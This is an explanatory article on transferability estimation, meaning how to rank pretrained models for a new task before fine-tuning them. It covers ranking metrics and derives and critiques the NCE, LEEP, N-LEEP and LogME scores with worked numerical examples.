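# Transferability estimation: predicting fine-tuning success from a pretrained model's frozen features

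## What a transferability score is and how it is judged

Transferability estimation is the problem of predicting how well a trained neural network will do on a new task before anyone trains it on that task. People now usually download a network that somebody else trained on a large general dataset (a pretrained model) and adapt it with a smaller labelled dataset of their own, rather than train one from scratch. Public repositories hold thousands of pretrained models, and few people can practically adapt more than a handful. A transferability score is a number, quick to compute for each candidate, that should indicate which ones are worth adapting.

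The best network varies from task to task in ways that are hard to guess. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 23 candidate networks for 3D medical scans to each of 14 tasks. No candidate finished in the top three on all of them. One network came first at outlining multiple sclerosis lesions and 21st at outlining the arteries inside the skull. One of the two candidates with no pretraining came second at estimating a patient's age from a brain scan.

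Exhaustive comparison of this kind is slow. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that fine-tuning one image network on one dataset of aircraft photographs took 161,000 seconds, or about 45 hours, including the search for good training settings. Extracting the features needed for a score from the unchanged network took 37 seconds.

### Probing, fine-tuning and what lies between

A classification network has two parts. The body turns an input $x$, such as an image or a sentence, into a vector of $d$ numbers called the features $\phi(x)$. The head, usually a single linear layer, turns the features into predictions. A pretrained model with its original head is called a source classifier. It predicts the classes of its original training set, such as the thousand object categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The new labelled task, called the target task,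 generally has different classes, so adapting the model requires replacing the head.

The user chooses how much else to change. With a linear probe, nothing else changes. The user runs the target inputs through the network once, keeps the resulting vectors (the frozen features) and trains a new linear head on them. Full fine-tuning also updates the weights of the body, which changes the features. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), common with large language models, changes the features too, but trains fewer parameters. It keeps each chosen weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a trained correction $BA$, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. For a $1000 \times 1000$ matrix and an inner dimension of 8, this means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

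The choice between a linear probe and fine-tuning affects accuracy because a linear probe cannot adapt the features to an unfamiliar domain. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) gives fine-grained tumour outlining and rare diseases as cases that often need partial or full fine-tuning. Most tests of transferability scores compare them with accuracy after full fine-tuning. The basic difficulty of transferability estimation is that a score computed from frozen features must predict an accuracy that depends on how fine-tuning changes those features.

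### The formal problem

Take $M$ pretrained models and a target dataset of $n$ labelled examples. Let $G_m$ be the test accuracy of model $m$ after fine-tuning with sensible settings. A transferability score gives each model a number $T_m$, which depends on the model and the target data and requires no fine-tuning. A perfect score would satisfy

$$T_m > T_k \iff G_m > G_k$$

for every pair of models. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, set the problem up in much this way. Only the order counts. A score may be a log-probability or a ratio of variances, and a value of −1.3 need not correspond to any particular accuracy.

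Some methods also use the data on which the model first trained, typically by measuring a distance between that dataset and the target dataset. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Model to Transfer?*, a survey of the field, call these methods source-dependent and the rest source-free. Singh and colleagues see little practical use for the source-dependent kind, because the original data is often unavailable or too large to store and the usual distance calculations are slow. The widely adopted scores, LEEP, LogME and H-score among them, are source-free. (LEEP does need the source classifier's predictions, but not the images from which it learned to make them.)

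The same formula can be used to rank models for a fixed dataset or to rank target tasks for a fixed model. *Newer is not always better* (Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder, 2021) calls these uses source model selection and target task selection. *LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) tested its score partly on target task selection. For each of two fixed networks, it built 200 target tasks by drawing random subsets of 2 to 100 classes from CIFAR100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. A two-class task is usually easier than a hundred-class task whichever network one starts from, so a score can do well in such a test by tracking task difficulty, which doesn't help a user choose among models for a single dataset.

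A transferability score can predict how well one model will do on different datasets and still be poor at choosing between models for one dataset. Bolya, Mittapalli and Hoffman (2021), in *Scalable Diverse Model Selection for Accessible Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned image networks of four designs, pretrained on eight datasets, on six target datasets, which gave 168 results to predict. The LEEP score's average correlation with final accuracy was 0.68 when they varied the target dataset for a fixed model, but 0.11 when they varied the model for a fixed target.

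### Measuring agreement with the truth

*How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual test of a score in three steps. The researcher computes the score for every model in a pool, fine-tunes every model to obtain the true accuracies, and then checks how well the scores predicted them. The models ordered by measured accuracy form the reference ranking. Four measures of agreement are in common use for the last step.

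Pearson correlation is the covariance of scores and accuracies divided by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{\sum_m (T_m - \bar T)(G_m - \bar G)}{\sqrt{\sum_m (T_m - \bar T)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_m (G_m - \bar G)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation $r$ equals 1 only if the points lie on a rising straight line, which is stricter than the formal problem requires. Suppose four models A, B, C and D reach 91%, 90%, 84% and 75% after fine-tuning and have transferability scores of 1000, 100, 10 and 1. The scores rank the models perfectly, but $r$ is only 0.61. Spearman correlation avoids this problem by replacing each value with its rank before applying the same formula.

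Kendall's $\tau$ works on pairs. A pair of models is concordant if score and accuracy put the two in the same order, and discordant if they disagree. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{M(M-1)/2}$$

so $\tau$ runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. It has a convenient reading, which You and colleagues point out: if one model has the higher score, the chance that it is also the better model is $(\tau+1)/2$.

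Plain $\tau$ counts every pair equally, whereas a user who wants one good model hardly cares about the order of the bad ones. Weighted Kendall correlation, $\tau_w$, meets this complaint. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, devised it for web graphs, after noticing that several ways of ranking Wikipedia's pages agreed closely on the famous pages and still had a low $\tau$, because millions of obscure pages added noise. Each pair receives a weight that depends on the ranks $r_i$ and $r_j$ of its members, with the best model at rank 1:

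$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{r_i} + \frac{1}{r_j}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is $+1$ for a concordant pair and $-1$ for a discordant one. Ties need a slightly different denominator. Singh and colleagues print the formula with the number of pairs as the denominator, which would give a perfect ranking of four models a score of 1.04.

If one score ranks the four models above B, A, C, D, with the top two swapped, and another ranks them A, B, D, C, with the bottom two swapped, each gets five of the six pairs right, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$ for both. Their $\tau_w$ values differ because the pair A–B has a weight of 1.5 and the pair C–D only 0.58, out of a total of 6.25. A discordant pair's weight is subtracted instead of added, which lowers the sum by twice that weight. The top swap therefore gives $\tau_w = (6.25 - 3)/6.25 = 0.52$, and the bottom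 swap gives $(6.25 - 1.17)/6.25 = 0.81$.

| | Top two swapped | Bottom two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kendall $\tau$ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weighted Kendall $\tau_w$ | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy lost by taking the top-scored model | 1 point | none |

Weighted Kendall has become the standard measure. You and colleagues interpret it as a probability, as they do plain Kendall, so that a $\tau_w$ of 0.5 means a 75% chance of a correct choice. This does not hold in general. In the example above, it would give 76% and 91% for the two scores, although both order 83% of the pairs correctly. The result can also depend on which ranking sets the weights. Agostinelli and colleagues use the ranking by true accuracy. SciPy, the Python library that many researchers use for the calculation, by default averages the results from weighting by each ranking. The two conventions agree for the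 swaps above but can differ. In a small example in SciPy's documentation, weighting by one list gives −0.42, weighting by the other gives −0.72, and the average is −0.57.

None of these rank measures shows how much accuracy is lost by a mistake. The top swap in the table scores a poor 0.52 but loses only one percentage point. Regret measures that loss directly. *Which Model to Transfer?* (Renggli, Pinto and colleagues, 2020) considers a user who can fine-tune only $B$ models, and defines regret as the accuracy of the best model in the whole pool minus the accuracy of the best among the $B$ chosen. The paper also divides regret by the error rate of the best chosen model, so that easy and hard datasets can be compared. Choosing model B at 90% when model A would have reached 91% then gives a relative regret of 10%, because a tenth of the remaining errors were avoidable.

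A score can have a decent rank correlation and still produce a useless shortlist. On the five tasks in which Tang and colleagues predicted a diagnosis or outcome for a whole patient, their score had an average $\tau$ of 0.35, better than the older scores they compared it with, but its three-model shortlists missed the best model every time. Three models drawn at random from the 23 would do equally badly about half the time. On the nine tasks of outlining structures in a scan, the average $\tau$ was only a little higher, at 0.43, but the shortlist included the best model four times, compared with about one expected by chance.

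The reference ranking is sometimes unreliable. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same small network from 12 different starting points on each of eight medical datasets. For breast ultrasound, the model pretrained on colon tissue came second or eleventh, depending on whether they ranked by accuracy or by AUROC, a measure less sensitive to unequal class sizes. That test set has only 156 images, so a single image changes accuracy by 0.6 of a percentage point. On blood-cell images, every starting point reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, and the ranking depended on differences in the third decimal place. No score can be expected to predict such an order, so a low correlation there is weak evidence against a score. Claßen and colleagues also object to relying on $\tau_w$ alone, because it overrates a score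 when one model dominates and the others are poorly ordered, so they report all three rank correlations.

### The linear probe as a baseline

An obvious alternative to inventing a score is to train a linear probe for each candidate model and rank the models by their probes' accuracy. With cross-validation, the user splits the labelled data into parts, trains the probe on all parts but one, tests it on the part left out, repeats this for each part, and averages the results. This measures the frozen features' accuracy on held-out data and needs no new theory. *SHiFT* (2022), which describes a search engine for pretrained models, notes that many regard this as the standard method and presents several newer scores as faster approximations to it.

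Three early scores did much worse than this baseline in an experiment by Bolya and colleagues. When ranking models, a logistic classifier trained on half of a 500-image sample and tested on the other half had an average Pearson correlation of 0.62 with final accuracy. Labelling each image by its nearest neighbour in feature space did almost as well, at 0.61. LEEP had 0.11, its predecessor NCE 0.02 and H-score −0.05. The classifier also beat these scores when ranking tasks, with 0.81. This evidence is limited to three early scores on fairly small image networks, and the sample was small for those scores, which all improved markedly with more images. LogME appeared at about the same time and was not in the comparison. Even so, a score has to improve on this simple method in some respect to be useful.

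Speed is less of an advantage than it sounds, though it is the one authors mention most. Every source-free score needs a pass of the target data through each model, and so does the probe. In the timing by You and colleagues, LogME took 50 seconds, 37 of them for feature extraction. On their small samples, Bolya and colleagues found that the steps after extraction took about 3 milliseconds per model for LEEP, 0.7 seconds for the logistic classifier (with a trivial correction for network depth) and 5 seconds for H-score, which requires inverting a large matrix. The often-cited factor of 3,000 is a saving over fine-tuning, and a probe would achieve most of it. *ModelLens* (2026) argues that with tens of thousands of candidates even one pass per model is too much, which rules out both probes and source-free scores.

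A more solid advantage of a score with a closed formula is that it needs no tuning. It takes one calculation per model and can use every label. A probe has a learning rate or a regularisation strength to set, and it must hold back labelled examples for testing, which is a problem when there are only a few per class. Renggli and colleagues trained each probe at two learning rates and repeated the procedure five times to get a stable figure, so 46 models and 19 tasks required 8,740 training runs.

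The largest possible gain is in predicting full fine-tuning, where the probe is far from perfect. Renggli and colleagues found that it worked well for choosing among specialist models, each pretrained on a different part of a large dataset, but rather poorly for choosing among different network designs pretrained on the same data. It did particularly badly on a task that involved locating a shape in synthetic images. Their crude remedy was to fine-tune both the model the probe ranked highest and the one with the best general reputation, then keep the better. On that task, in a pool of mid-sized networks, this improved the result by 36% over fine-tuning the probe's top two. A score that only approximates probe accuracy more quickly will make the same mistakes as the probe. To avoid them, it must include some information about how the features will change in training.

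## LEEP and related scores built on a source classifier's predictions

A source classifier assigns every image to one of its original categories, even if none of them fits. Given chest X-rays, an ImageNet model might classify most healthy lungs as "jellyfish" and most diseased ones as "sponge". These labels are wrong, but they separate the two target classes, so a new head on the same features could probably separate them too. Two of the earliest transferability scores, NCE and LEEP, are based on this idea. They measure how well the model's predictions over its source classes predict the target labels, without using the features directly.

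### Negative conditional entropy

Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, introduced negative conditional entropy (NCE) for datasets in which every input carries two labels, a source label $z$ and a target label $y$. The score needs only the labels. One counts how often each pair occurs,

$$\hat P(y,z) = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{i : y_i = y,\ z_i = z\}\bigr|,$$

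and computes how much uncertainty about $y$ remains once $z$ is known:

$$H(Y|Z) = -\sum_{y,z} \hat P(y,z)\,\log\frac{\hat P(y,z)}{\hat P(z)}, \qquad \text{NCE} = -H(Y|Z).$$

NCE reaches its maximum of 0 when each source label always occurs with the same target label, and it is lowest when the source label does not help predict the target label. Users of a downloaded model normally have no source labels for their own images. To compare NCE with their own score, Nguyen and colleagues therefore labeled each image with the source class that had the highest predicted probability.

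Tran and colleagues also proved a link to transfer. Let $l_Z$ be the source classifier's average log-likelihood on the source labels, meaning the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct one. Let $l_Y$ be the same quantity for the best new head on the target labels, with the features frozen. Then

$$l_Y \ \ge\ l_Z - H(Y|Z).$$

The proof builds a head that does this well. The head multiplies the source classifier's probability for each $z$ by $\hat P(y|z)$, the fraction of examples with source label $z$ that have target label $y$, and sums the products over $z$. On example $i$, this sum is at least as large as the single term for the example's own source label $z_i$. The logarithm of that term is the sum of two logarithms, which average to $-H(Y|Z)$ and $l_Z$ over the dataset. The best head does at least as well as this one, provided the set of allowed heads includes it.

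To test the score, Tran and colleagues used 437 yes-or-no attributes of faces, animals and birds. They trained a network on one attribute, froze it and fitted a linear classifier for each of the others. The classifiers' test error correlated strongly with the conditional entropy. They also tested a face recognition network, whose source labels were people's identities. Identity nearly determines whether a face is male (conditional entropy 0.017) but is much less informative about whether the mouth is open (0.551). The linear classifiers reached 99.2% and 90.1% accuracy on these attributes, while networks trained specifically for each reached 98.5% and 94.3%.

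Some of this correlation may have little to do with transfer. If only 2% of faces have an attribute, its conditional entropy is low for any source task, and a classifier that always predicts "no" is 98% accurate. Tran and colleagues found that the entropy of an attribute's labels alone correlated significantly with the error of networks trained from scratch.

### How LEEP works

LEEP, the log expected empirical prediction, uses the source classifier's full probabilities instead of its top choice. Write $\theta(x)_z$ for the probability that the source classifier gives to source class $z$ on input $x$. Take four target examples and a source classifier with two classes, $a$ and $b$:

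| Example | Target class | $\theta(x)_a$ | $\theta(x)_b$ | LEEP predictor's probability for the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.677 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.576 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.677 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.576 |

One pass through the model gives the two middle columns of probabilities. The next step is a joint table of target and source classes, in which each example contributes fractions instead of a whole count. To get the entry $\hat P(y,z)$, one adds up the probabilities $\theta(x)_z$ of all examples in target class $y$ and divides the total by $n$.

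The entry for class 1 and $a$ is $(0.9+0.7)/4 = 0.40$. Dividing each column by its total gives the conditional table $\hat P(y|z)$.

| | Joint with $a$ | Joint with $b$ | Given $a$ | Given $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.727 | 0.222 |
| Class 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.273 | 0.778 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |

The conditional table turns the source classifier into a classifier for the target task. It weights each column by the source probabilities:

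$$p(y|x) = \sum_z \hat P(y|z)\,\theta(x)_z$$

For $x_1$ this gives class 1 a probability of $0.9 \times 0.727 + 0.1 \times 0.222 = 0.677$. LEEP is the average log-likelihood of this predictor on the target data:

$$\text{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i|x_i) = \frac{-0.390-0.552-0.390-0.552}{4} = -0.471$$

NCE for the same data is 0. The top choices are $a, a, b, b$ and the target classes are 1, 1, 0, 0, so the source class determines the target class.

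The hard labels discard the classifier's confidence and all its predictions below the first choice. Suppose the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49 on every example, with the same top choices as before. NCE would still be 0, but LEEP would fall to −0.693, the value for guessing between two equally common classes. This lower score may not be justified. The source classifier's log-odds are a linear function of its features, so a retrained linear head could separate these examples perfectly by using larger weights. Low confidence is a bad sign only if it means that the classes will overlap on new images.

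### Two bounds, one of them faulty

Nguyen and colleagues place LEEP between two other quantities. Their lower bound uses NCE and the average log-probability of the source classifier's top choices $z_i$:

$$\text{LEEP} \ \ge\ \text{NCE} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\theta(x_i)_{z_i}$$

The four examples contradict the bound. The top choices have probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, whose logarithms average −0.299, so LEEP should be at least −0.299, but it is −0.471.

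The error is that the proof switches tables halfway through. Nguyen and colleagues follow the argument of Tran and colleagues and replace the average of $\log\hat P(y_i|z_i)$ with NCE. This is correct if $\hat P$ comes from hard counts, as in the earlier paper, but LEEP's table comes from soft counts. If the proof uses soft counts throughout, that average is −0.285 and the bound becomes $-0.285-0.299 = -0.584$, which LEEP satisfies. If it uses hard counts throughout, the predictor's own log-likelihood is −0.299 and the bound holds exactly. *PACTran* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeats the result in a stronger form, that LEEP is an upper bound on NCE alone, which the example also contradicts.

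The upper bound holds as long as the LEEP predictor is among the heads under consideration. LEEP then cannot exceed the average log-likelihood of the best retrained head on frozen features, because the best head in a set is at least as good as any other. The set of ordinary linear heads generally doesn't include the LEEP predictor. In the example, the predictor's probability for class 1 can never rise above 0.727, however much probability the source classifier assigns to $a$, whereas a logistic head's probability keeps climbing towards 1. Nguyen and colleagues satisfy the condition by adding the predictor to the set, which would mean training a linear head, comparing it with the predictor and keeping the better one, but they skip the comparison in their experiments. The bound also concerns likelihood on the training data, which is a guide to test accuracy only if the head doesn't overfit.

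Ding and colleagues object that LEEP's table is not the best of its kind. In the example, the hard-count table does better, scoring −0.299 against −0.471 for the soft-count table. Soft counting is the first round of expectation–maximisation, a standard fitting procedure, started from a table that ignores the source class. A second round would count each example mostly towards the source classes that best explain its label, raising the score to −0.366. Further rounds approach −0.299, the best possible score here. Because no round can lower the likelihood, LEEP is never lower than the score for guessing by class frequency, which is −0.693 in this example.

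In practice the better fit seems to matter little. Ding and colleagues replaced the single table with a Bayesian average over possible tables and tested it on 108 models for answering questions about images. With 200 labelled examples, the Kendall correlation with fine-tuned performance was 0.50, against 0.51 for plain LEEP. With 40 examples, it was 0.30 against 0.47. A variant that didn't require each column to sum to 1 did slightly better than LEEP, at 0.53 with 200 examples and 0.49 with 40.

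Their other, more serious objection is that LEEP fits its table and scores it on the same examples, so it behaves like a training error. If a model confidently puts ten images into ten different source classes, the table can match any labels, and LEEP is close to 0 even if the labels are random. This can easily happen with ImageNet's thousand classes when the target dataset is small.

### The original experiments

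In most of their tests, Nguyen and colleagues used LEEP to rank 200 target tasks for a fixed model, and either retrained only the head or fine-tuned the whole network. These are the Pearson correlations for transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR100 with an 18-layer network. The last row uses the F1 score, which suits classes of unequal size better than accuracy.

| Target tasks | Head only: LEEP | Head only: NCE | Fine-tuning: LEEP | Fine-tuning: NCE |
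|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 100 classes, all images | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| 5 classes, 50 images each | 0.798 | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.584 |
| The same, with 15% of labels wrong | 0.612 | 0.579 | 0.348 | 0.324 |
| 2 classes, one five times larger | 0.522 | 0.484 | 0.565 | 0.503 |

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that accuracy and all scores of this family tend to fall as the number of classes rises, so the near-perfect first row is the least informative. That row also provides no reason to prefer soft predictions to hard ones; the evidence for soft predictions comes from the small datasets. The largest gain in the table, 0.762 against 0.584, matches the improvement of "up to 30%" in the paper's abstract.

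LEEP was weaker on small tasks when the source network was trained on CIFAR10, which has only ten classes. Its correlation with fine-tuned accuracy was 0.396 for five-class tasks from CIFAR100 and 0.339 for four-class tasks from FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures. H-score, which unlike LEEP uses the network's features, reached 0.737 and 0.826 on the same tasks. LEEP beat H-score in 16 of the 23 settings, and the seven where it lost all used the CIFAR10 network. H-score failed to correlate significantly in 11 settings, all of them small tasks with the ImageNet network.

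LEEP also had some success at predicting more than final accuracy after fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues divided small tasks into five groups by score and compared each fine-tuned network with one trained from scratch on the same data. In the higher-scoring groups, the fine-tuned networks caught up with those trained from scratch in fewer passes through the data and finished further ahead of them. LEEP also had a correlation of 0.591, compared with 0.310 for NCE, with the accuracy of CNAPs, a method in which an auxiliary network adjusts the source model to a new task without further training.

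In a much smaller test, the one closest to a user's problem, Nguyen and colleagues tried to predict which of nine ImageNet networks of different designs would do best on the full CIFAR100 dataset. LEEP predicted accuracy well when they retrained only the head, while NCE misjudged one network badly. After full fine-tuning, none of LEEP, NCE, H-score or ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy well. They suggest that fine-tuned accuracy depends on a network's design and size, which the scores don't account for.

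### N-LEEP: clusters in place of source classes

Many pretrained models have no source classes. Self-supervised models, for instance, learn from unlabelled images by solving artificial problems, such as reordering shuffled pieces of a picture. Other models have too few classes or unsuitable ones. With two source classes and a hundred target classes, every LEEP prediction is a blend of the same two columns. Classes unrelated to the target task can still be useful, as the jellyfish example suggests, but Nguyen and colleagues expect the classifier to spread its probabilities more evenly on unfamiliar images, which lowers the score.

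Li, Jia and colleagues, in *Ranking Neural Checkpoints*, replace the source classes with clusters that they find in the target data. Their score, N-LEEP (the N stands for the normal, or Gaussian, distribution), takes the frozen features and reduces them by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, here enough of them to cover 80% of the total. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, a model of the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, with five clusters per target class. The probability that an example belongs to cluster $v$,

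$$P(v|x) \ \propto\ \pi_v\,\mathcal N(s\,|\,\mu_v,\Sigma_v),$$

takes the place of $\theta(x)_z$. In this formula $s$ is the reduced feature vector, and $\pi_v$, $\mu_v$ and $\Sigma_v$ are the cluster's weight, centre and covariance matrix. The remaining steps are those of LEEP.

Li and colleagues tested it on three pools of image networks and four target tasks: general objects, flowers, scenes and tissue slides. They searched thoroughly for good settings when fine-tuning each network. The table gives average Kendall correlations, with the test accuracy of a fully trained linear probe for comparison.

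| Pool | LEEP | N-LEEP | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 networks of one design, pretrained in different ways | not applicable | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 12 networks of one design, saved at different stages of pretraining | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 13 networks of different designs | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

N-LEEP beat LEEP in both pools where LEEP applies, and did best where the networks' training methods varied most. It again did worst on networks with different architectures. LEEP's three highest-scored networks included the best one for three of the four tasks in that pool, while N-LEEP's did for only one. Even so, the best of N-LEEP's top three came within 0.3% of the top accuracy on average.

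Li and colleagues conjecture that N-LEEP outperforms LEEP because a source classifier is often overconfident on unfamiliar data, whereas N-LEEP's cluster probabilities come from a model of the target data. They also mention that LEEP takes more computation when there are thousands of source classes, but the difference is negligible compared with the pass through the network that both scores require.

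Ding and colleagues repeated the comparison with far fewer labels, on 16 networks and nine tasks. The average Kendall correlation was 0.08 for LEEP and 0.40 for N-LEEP with two examples per class, and 0.13 and 0.50 with ten. A linear classifier trained on half of the examples and tested on the other half got 0.37 with two per class and 0.48 with ten, so N-LEEP did only slightly better than this obvious baseline. On tasks with fewer than ten classes, N-LEEP's correlation was only 0.08 with two examples per class and 0.15 with ten.

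Discarding the source classes, as N-LEEP does, can make the estimate worse when those classes suit the target task. In the question-answering experiment, all 108 models were classifiers whose source classes were answers to questions about images, and LEEP beat N-LEEP by 0.47 to 0.30 with 40 examples and by 0.51 to 0.48 with 200. N-LEEP also did poorly outside image tasks. When Ibrahim and colleagues applied it to networks that classify users of the streaming service Twitch from their friendships and gaming history, only one of its 12 correlations across target tasks was statistically significant.

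N-LEEP may return an undefined value on very small datasets. This sometimes happened in the medical experiments by Claßen and colleagues because some clusters had no usable covariance matrix. Their smallest sample, 5% of the breast ultrasound images, has about 27 images in two classes. Five clusters per class would leave fewer than three images per cluster on average, and a covariance matrix in $d$ dimensions needs at least $d+1$ points to be invertible. Claßen and colleagues could reduce the problem by using fewer clusters and keeping more of the variation in the features, but the user then has to choose these settings, which a score with a closed formula was supposed to avoid.

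LEEP does not require estimating a covariance matrix, and its rankings were the most consistent of the seven scores on the smaller medical datasets. Even so, LEEP ranked a network pretrained on abdominal scans first or fifth for breast ultrasound, depending on which 5% of the images Claßen and colleagues drew. Even when LEEP used all the training images, its ranking had low agreement with the fine-tuned ranking, as did those of the other scores.

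## LogME: the Bayesian evidence for a linear head

LogME, the logarithm of maximum evidence (You et al.), scores a linear head on a model's frozen features. It needs neither source classes nor clusters, so it also works for self-supervised models and for regression tasks, where the target is a number. The score is based on an average over all possible heads instead of the single best one.

### Why the best fit misleads

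The frozen features of the $n$ target examples form a matrix $F$, with one row per example and one column for each of the $D$ features. A linear head with weights $w$ predicts $Fw$. If there are at least as many features as examples, and no row is a linear combination of the others, then $Fw = y$ has a solution for every list of labels $y$, including random ones. This is common, because ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 2,048 features and many target datasets have fewer labelled images. All such models fit the training labels perfectly, so quality of fit can't rank them. With somewhat more examples than features, the fit is no longer perfect, but extra features still improve it whether or not they help on new data.

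The evidence is the probability density of the observed labels after averaging over all weights:

$$p(y|F) = \int p(y|F,w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

Here $p(w)$ is the prior, which describes the weights one would expect before seeing any labels. A head with many features can produce many different lists of labels, but the density over all possible lists must integrate to 1, so a more flexible head has less density available for any one of them. A model gets high evidence if a fair share of the plausible weights predict the actual labels, since a single setting that fits them among millions that don't adds almost nothing.

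Another way to see why this works is to split the evidence by the chain rule of probability:

$$\log p(y|F) = \sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i\,|\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},F)$$

Each term measures how well the head predicts one label after learning from the earlier ones. The evidence is therefore a sum of scores on labels the head has not yet seen, much as in cross-validation, but without holding any data back. (This reading is exact only if the prior and the noise level are fixed in advance. LogME fits both to the labels, so a little room for overfitting remains.)

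Kim and colleagues had already used Bayesian evidence in 2016 to choose between pretrained models, with a Bayesian support vector machine as the classifier, according to the survey by Ding, Jiang and colleagues.

### Deriving the score

The integral has a closed form if both the prior and the noise are Gaussian. You and colleagues give every weight a prior with mean 0 and precision $\alpha$ (precision is the inverse of variance), and assume that each label equals the head's prediction plus Gaussian noise of precision $\beta$. A large $\alpha$ keeps the weights near zero, and a large $\beta$ means that labels lie close to the predictions. The evidence becomes

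$$p(y|F,\alpha,\beta) = \left(\frac{\beta}{2\pi}\right)^{n/2}\left(\frac{\alpha}{2\pi}\right)^{D/2}\int e^{-\frac{\beta}{2}\|Fw-y\|^2-\frac{\alpha}{2}w^\top w}\,dw.$$

The exponent is quadratic in $w$. Let $A = \alpha I + \beta F^\top F$ and $m = \beta A^{-1}F^\top y$, which is the ordinary ridge regression solution. Completing the square around $m$ gives

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\|Fw-y\|^2+\frac{\alpha}{2}w^\top w = \frac{\beta}{2}\|Fm-y\|^2+\frac{\alpha}{2}m^\top m+\frac12 (w-m)^\top A\,(w-m).$$

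Only the last term depends on $w$, and its Gaussian integral is $(2\pi)^{D/2}|A|^{-1/2}$. Taking logarithms gives the log evidence:

$$\mathcal L = \frac n2\log\beta-\frac n2\log 2\pi-\frac\beta2\|Fm-y\|^2-\frac\alpha2 m^\top m+\frac D2\log\alpha-\frac12\log|A|$$

The first three terms are the log-likelihood of the labels under the weights $m$. The fourth lowers the score if those weights are large compared with the prior. The last two terms contain the penalty for flexibility, which is easier to see after combining them. If $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_D$ are the eigenvalues of $F^\top F$, meaning the squared size of the features along each of their principal directions, then

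$$\frac D2\log\alpha-\frac12\log|A| = -\frac12\sum_{i=1}^D\log\left(1+\frac{\beta\sigma_i}{\alpha}\right).$$

Every direction along which the features vary lowers the evidence, but a direction that helps to predict the labels offsets this reduction by improving the fit.

The remaining step is to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$. You and colleagues take the values that maximise $\mathcal L$, starting from $\alpha=\beta=1$ and alternating between computing $m$ and applying these updates:

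$$\gamma=\sum_{i=1}^D\frac{\beta\sigma_i}{\alpha+\beta\sigma_i},\qquad \alpha\leftarrow\frac{\gamma}{m^\top m},\qquad \beta\leftarrow\frac{n-\gamma}{\|Fm-y\|^2}$$

The quantity $\gamma$ is the effective number of parameters. A direction contributes nearly 1 if the data determine its weight and nearly 0 if the prior does. Subtracting $\gamma$ from $n$ corrects the noise estimate for the parameters used in fitting, as $n-1$ does in a sample variance. In the LogME paper's experiments, the updates converged within three rounds.

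LogME is the maximised log evidence divided by $n$, because $\mathcal L$ grows in proportion to the number of examples. At the maximum the updates no longer change anything, so $\beta\|Fm-y\|^2 = n-\gamma$ and $\alpha m^\top m=\gamma$. The two quadratic terms therefore always add up to $-n/2$, and the score simplifies to

$$\text{LogME}=\frac12\log\beta-1.419-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^D\log\left(1+\frac{\beta\sigma_i}{\alpha}\right),$$

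where 1.419 is $\tfrac12(1+\log 2\pi)$. So the score depends on how small the estimated noise is and on how much flexibility the head needed to make it that small.

For classification, LogME converts the labels to one-hot form, with one column per class that holds a 1 for members of the class and a 0 for all other examples. It treats each column as a separate regression, with its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and averages the results.

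### A four-point example

Suppose a dataset has four examples with labels $y=(1,1,-1,-1)$, treated as a single regression target. Model A has one feature, with values $(2,1,-1,-2)$. Model B has the same feature and a second one, $(3,-3,-3,3)$, which is larger in magnitude and uncorrelated with the labels.

For model A, $F^\top F = 10$ and $F^\top y = 6$. The first round of updates moves $(\alpha,\beta)$ from $(1,1)$ to $(3.06, 7.19)$, and the second moves it to $(2.90, 7.49)$. The values converge to $(2.88, 7.50)$ for model A and $(6.64, 4.76)$ for model B.

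| Part of LogME | Model A | Model B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, $\tfrac12\log\beta$ | 1.01 | 0.78 | −0.23 |
| Constant | −1.42 | −1.42 | 0 |
| Penalty for the useful feature | −0.41 | −0.26 | +0.15 |
| Penalty for the irrelevant feature | 0 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| LogME | −0.82 | −1.31 | −0.49 |

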